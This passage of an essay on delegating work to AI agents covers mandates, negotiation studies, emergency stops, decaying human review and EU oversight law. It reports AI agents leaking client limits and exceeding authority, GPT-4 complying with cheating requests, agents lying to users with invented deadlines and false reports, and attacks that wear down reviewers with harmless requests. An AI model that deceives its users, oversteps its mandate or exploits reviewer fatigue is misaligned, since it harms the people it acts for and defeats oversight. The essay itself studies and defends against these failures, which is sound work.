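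| Log | Keep every email received and sent, with the rule applied, as an official record |
| Stop control | The duty officer or her deputy can block the agent's outgoing mail |
| Owner | The head of news, by name |

A train derails at a railway junction at 12:55 a.m. At 1:10, before any news site has reported the accident, a local reporter asks the agent for background on the junction without mentioning the derailment. The agent sends a leaflet that the ministry published in March to celebrate ten years of safer signals there. By morning the leaflet is on the front page next to a photograph of the wreck.

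The lawyers had cleared the acknowledgement, the leaflet was public and accurate, and nobody had mentioned an injury. Whoever wrote the mandate assumed that a published document is always safe to send, and on nearly every night it is. The head of news could add a rule about railway junctions, but it wouldn't cover an accident involving a bridge or a ferry. It would be simpler to let the agent send only acknowledgements between midnight and 6 a.m. The ministry would lose very little, because a journalist who wants a leaflet at 1 a.m. can usually wait.

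### How far leaders delegate now

Most leaders who use AI for their own decisions seem to want advice from it. BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed some 2,400 executives for its *AI Radar 2026* and found that 42% of chief executives personally used AI agents every week. The figure doesn't separate agents that summarise a market from agents that sign a contract. BCG distinguishes execution agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, from decision agents, which compare options and recommend one. Execution agents are more widely used, and fewer than a fifth of the leaders ranked decision-making among their top priorities for AI investment. BCG, which sells a product called the Executive Decision Agent, presents this as a gap to close.

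Politicians who have acknowledged using AI also mostly describe using it for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Albania went further, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. The government gave few details of how people would check those decisions.

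Companies mostly delegate small, repetitive deals to AI agents. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers, which human buyers could never find the time to do.

Preferring advice to delegation may lead to worse results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Players could use a different AI helper in each game, all powered by the same model: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, or a delegate that played for them. The adviser was the most popular, preferred by 44% of players compared with 19% for the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Players with an adviser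 often changed or ignored its proposals, and their changes usually made the trades worse.

The researchers chose a game in which the AI already outperformed people and every chip had a known value. An executive who overrides an agent may have information the agent lacks. The result therefore supports delegating narrow, measurable tasks more strongly than it supports delegating strategy.

### Rules, goals and dishonesty

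How someone words a mandate can change what they are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a test of honesty in which people rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting a higher number. Some reported their own rolls, and others instructed software, in one of three ways, to report for them.

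| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| Software, with a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Software, trained on example data the person chose | About 50% |
| Software, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A rule such as "when I roll a two, report a six" explicitly instructs the software to lie, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit can get it to lie without saying so. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, which was about the same share as with explicit rules. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents.

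GPT-4 was more likely than people to carry out requests to cheat, however. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that human agents carried out 42% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, even though complying earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. A sales director who tells her staff to mislead customers can expect some of them to refuse, and delegating to software like GPT-4 would weaken that check.

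General reminders about fairness did little to stop the newer models in the study from misreporting die rolls. A specific ban, added at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the stakes were a few cents, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding about people doesn't depend on the model. Goals such as "maximise overnight profit" and "protect the minister's reputation" let the writer avoid asking how the agent will achieve them, so the two mandates above spell out permitted actions and forbid particular ones.

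### Whether agents keep to their limits

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested mandates much like the retailer's. An agent negotiated a refund, a bill or a sale for a simulated client. It could accept a good offer by itself, had to ask about a middling one and could never accept one below a fixed limit. In 30% of the situations, the client tightened the limit partway through. Liu tested 17 openly available models and counted a success only if the agent reached the right outcome without disloyalty, unauthorised steps or leaks.

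The best model succeeded in 75% of cases and the worst in 6%, while a simple hand-written program succeeded in 92%. Of the agreements reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The most common problem in most models was revealing the client's limit. One agent told a broadband company that its client wanted at least $145, and the company paid exactly $145. After the client tightened the limit, 13% of agreements met only the old one. The models were small by the standards of late 2026 and ran with little or no reasoning, so leading commercial agents, which Liu didn't test, may do much better.

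The remedy is to enforce the limits in software outside the model. Such a check prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements by the one model Liu tested it on, but it didn't prevent leaks because it didn't read the messages. If the retailer's manager decides at 10 p.m. that nothing should sell below £190, she should change the price floor in the pricing system as well as telling the agent.

Liang and Xu found that a model's capability matters most for avoiding bad deals. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, using nine models of different strengths from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. An automatic profit check would block such contracts, whichever model a company uses.

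In the same experiment, one line of the instructions told both sides how patient each agent was, and that line accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the gains. A company can tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost nothing, even when the company is in a hurry. But the agents took almost three rounds on average to agree, where theory predicted 1.25. At the costs of delay that Liang and Xu assumed, this wasted 21 to 34% of the possible gains.

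Letting the agent ask questions before it starts also improves results. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given written preferences with agents that could consult a simulated user. Consultation throughout raised the payoff by an average of 13.7% across seven games and eight models. A conversation at the start, followed by a user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you", raised it by 7%. An owner could therefore get about half the benefit from one conversation beforehand, without being available while the agent works.

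Consultation created a new problem, because the agents sometimes misled their users. In 14.3% of the games, an agent misreported an offer, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One told its user it would close the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. None of this earned the agents better deals, so a manager can't detect it from the results. When an agent asks her to approve a price at 9 p.m., the message should include the rival's web page as well as the agent's account of it.

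### A delegate who can't give way

A limit on an agent's authority can strengthen its owner's bargaining position as well as protect them. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may come from binding oneself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who sends an agent authorised to pay at most $16,000. The board of directors that set this limit can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept.

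The tactic fails if the seller has done the same thing at $19,000. Suppose the seller would take anything above $14,000, and two flexible sides would settle at $17,000. The buyer then gains $20,000 minus the price, and the seller gains the price minus $14,000.

| | Seller flexible | Seller committed to $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer flexible | Sale at $17,000; each gains $3,000 | Sale at $19,000; buyer gains $1,000, seller $5,000 |
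| Buyer committed to $16,000 | Sale at $16,000; buyer gains $4,000, seller $2,000 | No sale; neither gains anything |

With these numbers, either side gains on average by committing as long as the chance that the other has also committed is below 50%. If each side commits half the time, they lose a quarter of the sales that would have benefited both. Schelling described how both sides could commit by post, when each signs a binding letter before the other's arrives. The same can happen to two companies that write their agents' mandates on the same afternoon.

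AI agents make it easier to commit through a stubborn delegate. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company has to find a stubborn human, but can in principle give an AI agent almost any preferences. They warn of a race to the bottom in which each side chooses a more stubborn agent and the gains disappear. Pricing software can already commit a company in this way, and in Brown and MacKay's model a fast firm uses it to push up a slow firm's prices. Commitment can also hurt both sides. If two retailers each tell their agents to stay £1 below the other, and the agents take turns cutting the price, one cut every five minutes, the price of a £199 coffee machine falls to £165 in under three hours.

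Schelling's buyer wants the seller to know the limit, while Liu's agents lost money by revealing theirs. This is because $16,000 is well below what the house is worth to the buyer, whereas $145 was the least the client would take. A company should therefore reveal a limit only if it would be happy to close the deal there. The limit also has to be hard to change. If the seller knows that the agent can ring a manager for another $2,000, the seller will wait for the call. Every escalation rule that protects the company from a stalemate therefore also weakens its bargaining position. In practice, few commitments are absolute. Dutta (2021), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, treats commitment as a penalty for backing down, and in his model bargainers who know each other well agree at once. With a supplier it deals with every month, a company probably gains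 more from avoiding a stalemate than from getting a slightly better price.

People also compete differently when they think their opponent is a machine. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 participants played repeated auctions for a 100-point prize in which both bidders paid their final bids. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep raising, and 14% of pairs paid more than the prize on average. Telling participants that they might face a human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, regardless of who they actually faced. Telling them that they might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling the opponent just "an AI" had no detectable effect.

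A company has reason not to advertise its agent as a ruthless optimiser, because both players ended with a profit in only 5.1% of pairs that included an AI, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Some pairs of people took turns winning cheaply, which pairs with an AI seldom did. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to their own agents, which had learned from games in which such turn-taking was rare. A company that wants its agent to be able to end a price war has to build and test it for that.

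### Stopping an agent halfway

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an October 2026 post that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task", which he called an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that companies already limit powerful employees' privileges and log what they do, because anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. He said companies should treat AI models the same way, with controls outside the model and tamper-proof records. Microsoft sells both AI and software for controlling it, so the advice suits its business, but recent events support it. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) connects his post to several incidents in which models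 from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and one in which an Anthropic model sent police a false tip about a homicide.

A control outside the model can stop an agent by removing its access. The retailer's manager can revoke the agent's password to the pricing system, so any price change it later attempts will fail. She shouldn't have to rely on the agent obeying a message to stop.

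Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a retailer's order for 500 coffee machines from a supplier that charges £150 each to one that charges £146, which would save £2,000. The manager is alarmed by something in the log and stops the agent after it has cancelled the old order but before it has placed the new one. If nobody notices the missing order until both suppliers have sold out, the retailer loses 500 sales at a margin of £49 each, or £24,500.

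Whether she should stop it anyway depends on what she fears. Suppose the agent would finish in two minutes, and an attacker controlling it could do £500,000 of damage in that time. Stopping at once is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of an attack is above about 5% (£24,500 divided by £500,000). If she only suspects that the agent has misread the new supplier's terms, she should let it finish and cancel the new order in the morning.

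The manager shouldn't have to work out at night how much disruption stopping the agent would cause. The owner can reduce that disruption by having the agent place the new order before it cancels the old one. An interruption then leaves the retailer with too many machines for a while, which is a smaller problem than having none. The agent's offers to suppliers can expire after an hour, so that no one can accept them the day after it is stopped. The manager can also have two buttons, one that pauses the agent at the next safe point and one that cuts it off immediately. The retailer should test both on an ordinary afternoon, when staff are there to finish by hand whatever the agent leaves undone.

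## Keeping human review of AI agents effective

A good mandate reduces the number of questions an agent has to ask, but someone still has to check its work. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day that a person should check, such as refunds, price changes and customer emails. At three minutes each, the checks take 100 hours, which is more than twelve people can do in an eight-hour day. One reviewer working without a break would have about 14 seconds for each action. If she took the full three minutes, she would finish 160, and the other 1,840 would either wait or go ahead unchecked.

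Adding agents is also much cheaper than adding reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways these systems can fail.

### How review decays

Even a reviewer with enough time can gradually stop reviewing. For example, a manager who has approved 40 sensible price changes in a row may approve the next one without reading it, which is called approval fatigue. If the agent reports that a rival charges £129, she may believe it even though the attached web page shows that £129 is a monthly instalment. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. If the agent asks her to approve the twelfth step of a plan and she didn't follow the first eleven, she lacks situation awareness, an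 up-to-date grasp of what is happening and why. After a year in which the agent has set every price, she may also have lost her feel for what customers will pay.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the last two problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. They are then least prepared to step in when the system fails and they are most needed.

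Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents will learn to write more such summaries, making careful review even less likely.

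Their position paper predicts the feedback loop but includes no experiment. Other researchers have measured parts of the argument. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola describes his own finding that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. But the people in these studies were using AI for their own tasks. Someone who approves an agent's refunds all day might lose her skill faster or slower than they did.

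Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. Users do seem to adapt somewhat. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so more often, but they may still be watching the agent, since Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they also interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

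### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work. They evidently read some of what it shows them, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another one.

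Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run.

| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
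| All testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% |

The testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product whose automatic check performed better, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer would probably read more carefully if a command threatened her own company's database. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

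People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the ten that an AI model had picked out. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

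| Group | Requests to answer | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Approved what the AI model picked out | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who reviewed every action spent only about eight seconds on each and still blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. However, they had just 18 actions to judge, each described in plain language. Coding agents often show commands instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not shown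 what the command would do.

The AI model in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Even perfect filtering doesn't help if the reviewer approves the action. The rule-writers did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, and its difference from the AI-filtered group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the owner of a mandate should use "ask" only where she expects to know more later.

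### Twice the output and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the best long-term study of a company, found no sign that more mistakes were getting through, although one would expect more if review has decayed this far. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

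| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed code changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes with 1.5 times as many reviewers. These figures and the shares in the table imply that about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

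The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people stopped looking for. Or the lost human review may never have caught much, since people approved half of all changes without comment even before the target.

But reversals are a poor measure of missed errors. A company reverses a change only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and finds undoing the change easier than patching the fault. The measure therefore becomes less reliable as review weakens. Suppose four changes in every 100 are faulty and people notice and reverse half of them, making two reversals. If the number of faulty changes doubles to eight but people look less closely and notice only a quarter, there are still two reversals.

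He et al. acknowledge that reversals miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also found no increase in how often developers had to fix AI-written changes within two weeks, but they could match fixes only to the same code repository, not the same file. They reasonably interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Detecting slow damage would need a different test. The company could take 200 changes from before the target and 200 from after it, remove the dates and ask experienced engineers to look for faults in all of them.

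Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in human review in leading open-source AI projects. Over the period they analysed, which ran to June 2026, the projects produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Part of that fall may be because individual code changes got longer. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author. But some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

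### Choosing what people look at

A company that can't review everything carefully has to decide what to leave out. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 daily actions are faulty, a careful three-minute look catches 80% of faults, and a 14-second look catches 10%. The 10% figure lies between those for Anthropic's fresh and tired testers. Suppose also that the 100 riskiest actions include 12 of the 20 faults. The table's figures for the AI check come from an internal Anthropic test, in which the software missed 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones.

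| Design | Human time a day | Faults stopped in time | Faults found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval of every action | 100 hours | 16 | 0 |
| One person approves every action | 8 hours | 2 | 0 |
| Careful approval of the 100 riskiest | 5 hours | 10 | 0 |
| AI check, with a person deciding on whatever it blocks | 1.2 hours | 13 | 0 |
| Careful review of a random 300 the next day | 15 hours | 0 | 2 or 3 |

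A person who must approve every action an AI agent takes would stop five times as many faults by carefully reviewing only the riskiest 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached a similar result in a simulation of a reviewer who tires, though it did not test people. It found that a system that refers more actions to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer.

Approval by risk is already common. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. The weak point is the rule that decides which actions are risky. In the example, eight of the 20 faults lie outside the 100 riskiest actions, perhaps because an action such as a £5 refund looks harmless on its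 own but does harm when the agent repeats it for 3,000 customers.

The AI check does best in the table, but its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The company can lower the risk of misses by following Anthropic's design and showing the checking software the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

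Random sampling can't stop faulty actions because the review happens afterwards, but it can show how often the other methods fail. If 1% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one faulty action. So if a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong in a sample of that size, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of actions are faulty.

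That assumes she recognises every fault she sees. If she catches 80%, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91%. If she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it falls to 34%, and finding no faults is only weak evidence that there are few. Sampling also often misses rare faults. When one action in 1,000 is faulty, even a perfect reviewer has only a 26% chance of finding a fault in a sample of 300. A company that fears a single catastrophic payment should therefore check every large payment and sample the small ones.

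Delays can let some of that later review prevent mistakes. If mass emails and large refunds wait an hour before they go out, a reviewer who finds a fault in that time can still stop them. The delay takes no attention unless someone looks, and actions that the company can easily undo needn't wait. For the same reason, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, since developers can restore the earlier version. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that every request should show whether the action can be undone.

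Rotating reviewers keeps them alert but doesn't give them more time or clearer requests. If a fresh reviewer took over after every 50 requests, the 2,000 daily actions would take 40 stints. By Anthropic's figures, that would at best keep reviewers near the 17% they caught early on. Rotation is more useful for preserving skill, for example if each manager sets prices without the agent one week in six.

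Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear them down. An attacker who controls an agent could send 60 harmless requests before the harmful one, and by Anthropic's figures this would cut the chance that the reviewer catches it from 17% to 5%. A sudden rise in requests should therefore pause the agent. Similarly, after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops acting automatically and goes back to asking its user.

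### Deliberate pacing

The best moment for review is often partway through a task, after the agent has made an important choice but before it has built much on it. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) define deliberate pacing as intentionally adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real opportunity to oversee it. They distinguish speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is distributed over time), so an agent can pause for review and still work at full speed between pauses.

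They propose judging each pause by how long it delays the agent, how much human attention it needs and what opportunity for oversight it creates. Suppose an agent has to rewrite the delivery terms on 200 product pages. It spends five minutes drafting a standard clause and two hours adapting it to each product.

| When the manager steps in | Delay to the agent | Attention needed | Opportunity created |
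|---|---|---|---|
| After all 200 pages | None | 10 hours | She can reject the work, but an error in the clause means redoing every page |
| Once, after the standard clause | 30 minutes, until she is free | 10 minutes | She can correct the clause before the agent copies it |
| After every page | 17 hours, at five minutes a reply | 10 hours | She can correct each page, though most of the text is the same |

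The single pause is clearly best here, and she could also review a sample of 20 finished pages in another hour. A pause before the agent had drafted the clause would have given her nothing to judge. In other work, the important choice is harder to locate. If the agent picks a supplier in its third step and a delivery date in its ninth, a pause after the third step may be too early for a reviewer to see that the supplier can't meet the date.

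The delay and the attention can both be measured in minutes, but the opportunity has no agreed unit. A rough substitute is the share of the work she can still change with little effort, which is nearly all of it after the clause and very little after page 200. Reichel and colleagues have not tested their proposal, which they based on 20 earlier sources about slowing down software development, most of which predate agents. They plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review at the end.

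### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
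- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

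The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). Many agents will also fall outside them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on their purpose. An agent that ranks university applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that matches the price of coffee machines probably wouldn't. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the oversight rules suit agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

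Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review in a day. A university could train an admissions officer, give her a stop button, warn her about automation bias and then send her 2,000 rankings to review in one working day. The legality of this might depend on whether "necessary support" includes enough time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address duties such as remaining aware of automation bias. An inspector can confirm that the officer attended the training, but she could understand automation bias and still approve every ranking after spending 14 seconds on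 each.

### Testing whether review is real

A company can measure how well its human review works without waiting for an inspector. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to do this, which are more useful together.

| Test | Sign of trouble | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors among the requests | The reviewer approves them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
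| Record the time for each item | Hard items take no longer than easy ones | She may leave a request open while she makes coffee |
| Track how often she overrides the agent | The rate falls month after month | The agent may have improved |
| Count how often she asks for more information | She stops asking when the stakes rise | The requests may have become clearer |

Planted errors are the most direct test. The company can change only the text that the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did, so that approving it does no harm. If she catches 14 of 20 errors, her true rate is probably between 48 and 85%, so one month's result can distinguish a reviewer who reads the text from one who approves everything, but it can't rank two good reviewers. The company should place some of the errors late in a shift and repeat the test after several months. Spatola likewise recommends testing people after repeated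 exposure to a system, because their vigilance when they start is a poor guide to their vigilance months later.

Time per item should be compared with the minimum time a careful review takes. If careful colleagues need at least 40 seconds to read a refund request, and half of a reviewer's approvals take less than ten, she isn't reading those requests. The company should look at her workload before it blames her.

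The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer handles 2,000 requests in a month and rejects 1% of them. A colleague then rechecks 300 of the requests she approved and finds six, or 2%, that she should have rejected. That implies she missed about 40 faulty requests over the month and caught 20, or about a third of the total. Without the second check, the company might have taken the 1% as proof that the agent was excellent.

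Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming to score well on it. A reviewer who knows that the company wants to see 40 seconds per item can just wait 40 seconds. Managers can reduce that temptation by responding to poor results with a break, a change of task or a smaller workload, and by keeping those results out of pay reviews. They should also choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, which rules out a sales director whose bonus depends on the sales the agent makes overnight.

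These tests measure attention, but a vigilant reviewer may still not understand the system she is reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together they must understand the design, what the work does and how they produced it, though no one person has to know everything. If they can't, they must pause that work and any release that depends on it until they can.

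No company has yet published results from such audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to work partly by deterrence. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A retailer could try a small version before it renews a pricing agent's mandate. An auditor would pick one night from the past month and ask the sales director why the agent made that night's price changes, what it would have done if the rival's price had been £20 lower, and how she would have set the prices herself.

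## Protecting deliberation in boards, cabinets and legislatures

An auditor can check whether a sales director understands last Tuesday's prices, but the company's board must decide whether to fight a price war. Boards, cabinets and legislatures settle such questions by deliberation, which means weighing reasons with others, including opponents, before making a binding decision. Deliberation takes time because people have to read, meet, object and sometimes change their minds.

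Suppose a rival offers to sell a retailer a warehouse lease for £6 million if the retailer accepts by midnight. By 6 p.m. the chief executive's AI agents have valued the lease at £7 million. One of the other eight directors knows from a former job that the landlord plans to demolish the building, but the plan isn't in any file the agents can read. If the chief executive calls three of the eight at random, she has a three-in-eight chance of reaching the one who knows.

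A proper board meeting would probably bring out that fact. It would also give a director who dislikes the purchase a chance to ask what happens to the rent if sales fall. Directors who have had their say are more likely to stand by the decision if it turns out badly. The minutes would record why the board bought the lease, so a later board could see which assumption was wrong.

Consent matters even more in a legislature, because a law also binds the people who voted for the losing side. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, summarises the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that a collective decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences is not enough. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal hearing, and they must be able to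 trace the outcome back to the discussion. Even a long meeting does not meet these conditions if participants are afraid to contradict the chairman.

### Useful delay and mere delay

A delay is useful if something happens during it that could improve the decision or make people more willing to accept it. Suppose a planning bill takes 60 days to pass. Hearings take six days, redrafting takes four, and the opposition spends ten consulting the affected towns. For the other 40 days, the bill waits for a place on the agenda. Cutting that wait to ten days would halve the total without removing any deliberation. Only the people who control the agenda can make that cut, although AI could shorten the redrafting.

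A quiet week can still be useful if tempers cool or members hear from constituents. As with waiting to answer a rumour, though, it is only a delay if nobody can say what the extra time might bring.

### Why speed favours executives

The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that the separation of powers assumes legislatures write general rules for the future, courts judge past events, and executives deal with the present. A legislature's rules work only if the future stays similar enough to what its members had in mind, so laws go out of date sooner when society changes faster. The legislature then writes vaguer laws and lets the executive fill in the details, or it grants emergency powers, and both responses move power to the executive even if nobody sets out to seize it.

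The size of the effect depends on how long a law stays adequate compared with how long it takes to replace. Suppose a legislature needs two years to replace a law and starts only when the old one no longer fits. If each law fits for ten years, the law is outdated for two years in every twelve, or 17% of the time. If each fits for only three years, the share rises to 40%, and halving the drafting time to one year would then reduce it to 25%. While a law is outdated, officials have to decide what to do with rules that no longer match the facts. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the EU's AI Act is already in this position with AI agents.

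In *Social Acceleration* (2005, in English 2013), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that technology, markets and media keep speeding up but the process of forming a common political will does not, so democracy falls behind the society it is supposed to govern. Agreement may even take longer than before, because a more varied society shares fewer assumptions. Politicians then mostly react, and the decisions that shape people's lives move to faster institutions such as markets and courts. Scheuerman sees power moving from the legislature to the cabinet, but on Rosa's account the cabinet is falling behind as well.

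Both wrote before language models existed, and neither measured how much power had shifted because of speed. Wars, party discipline and the size of modern government have also strengthened executives, and their effects are hard to separate from those of acceleration.

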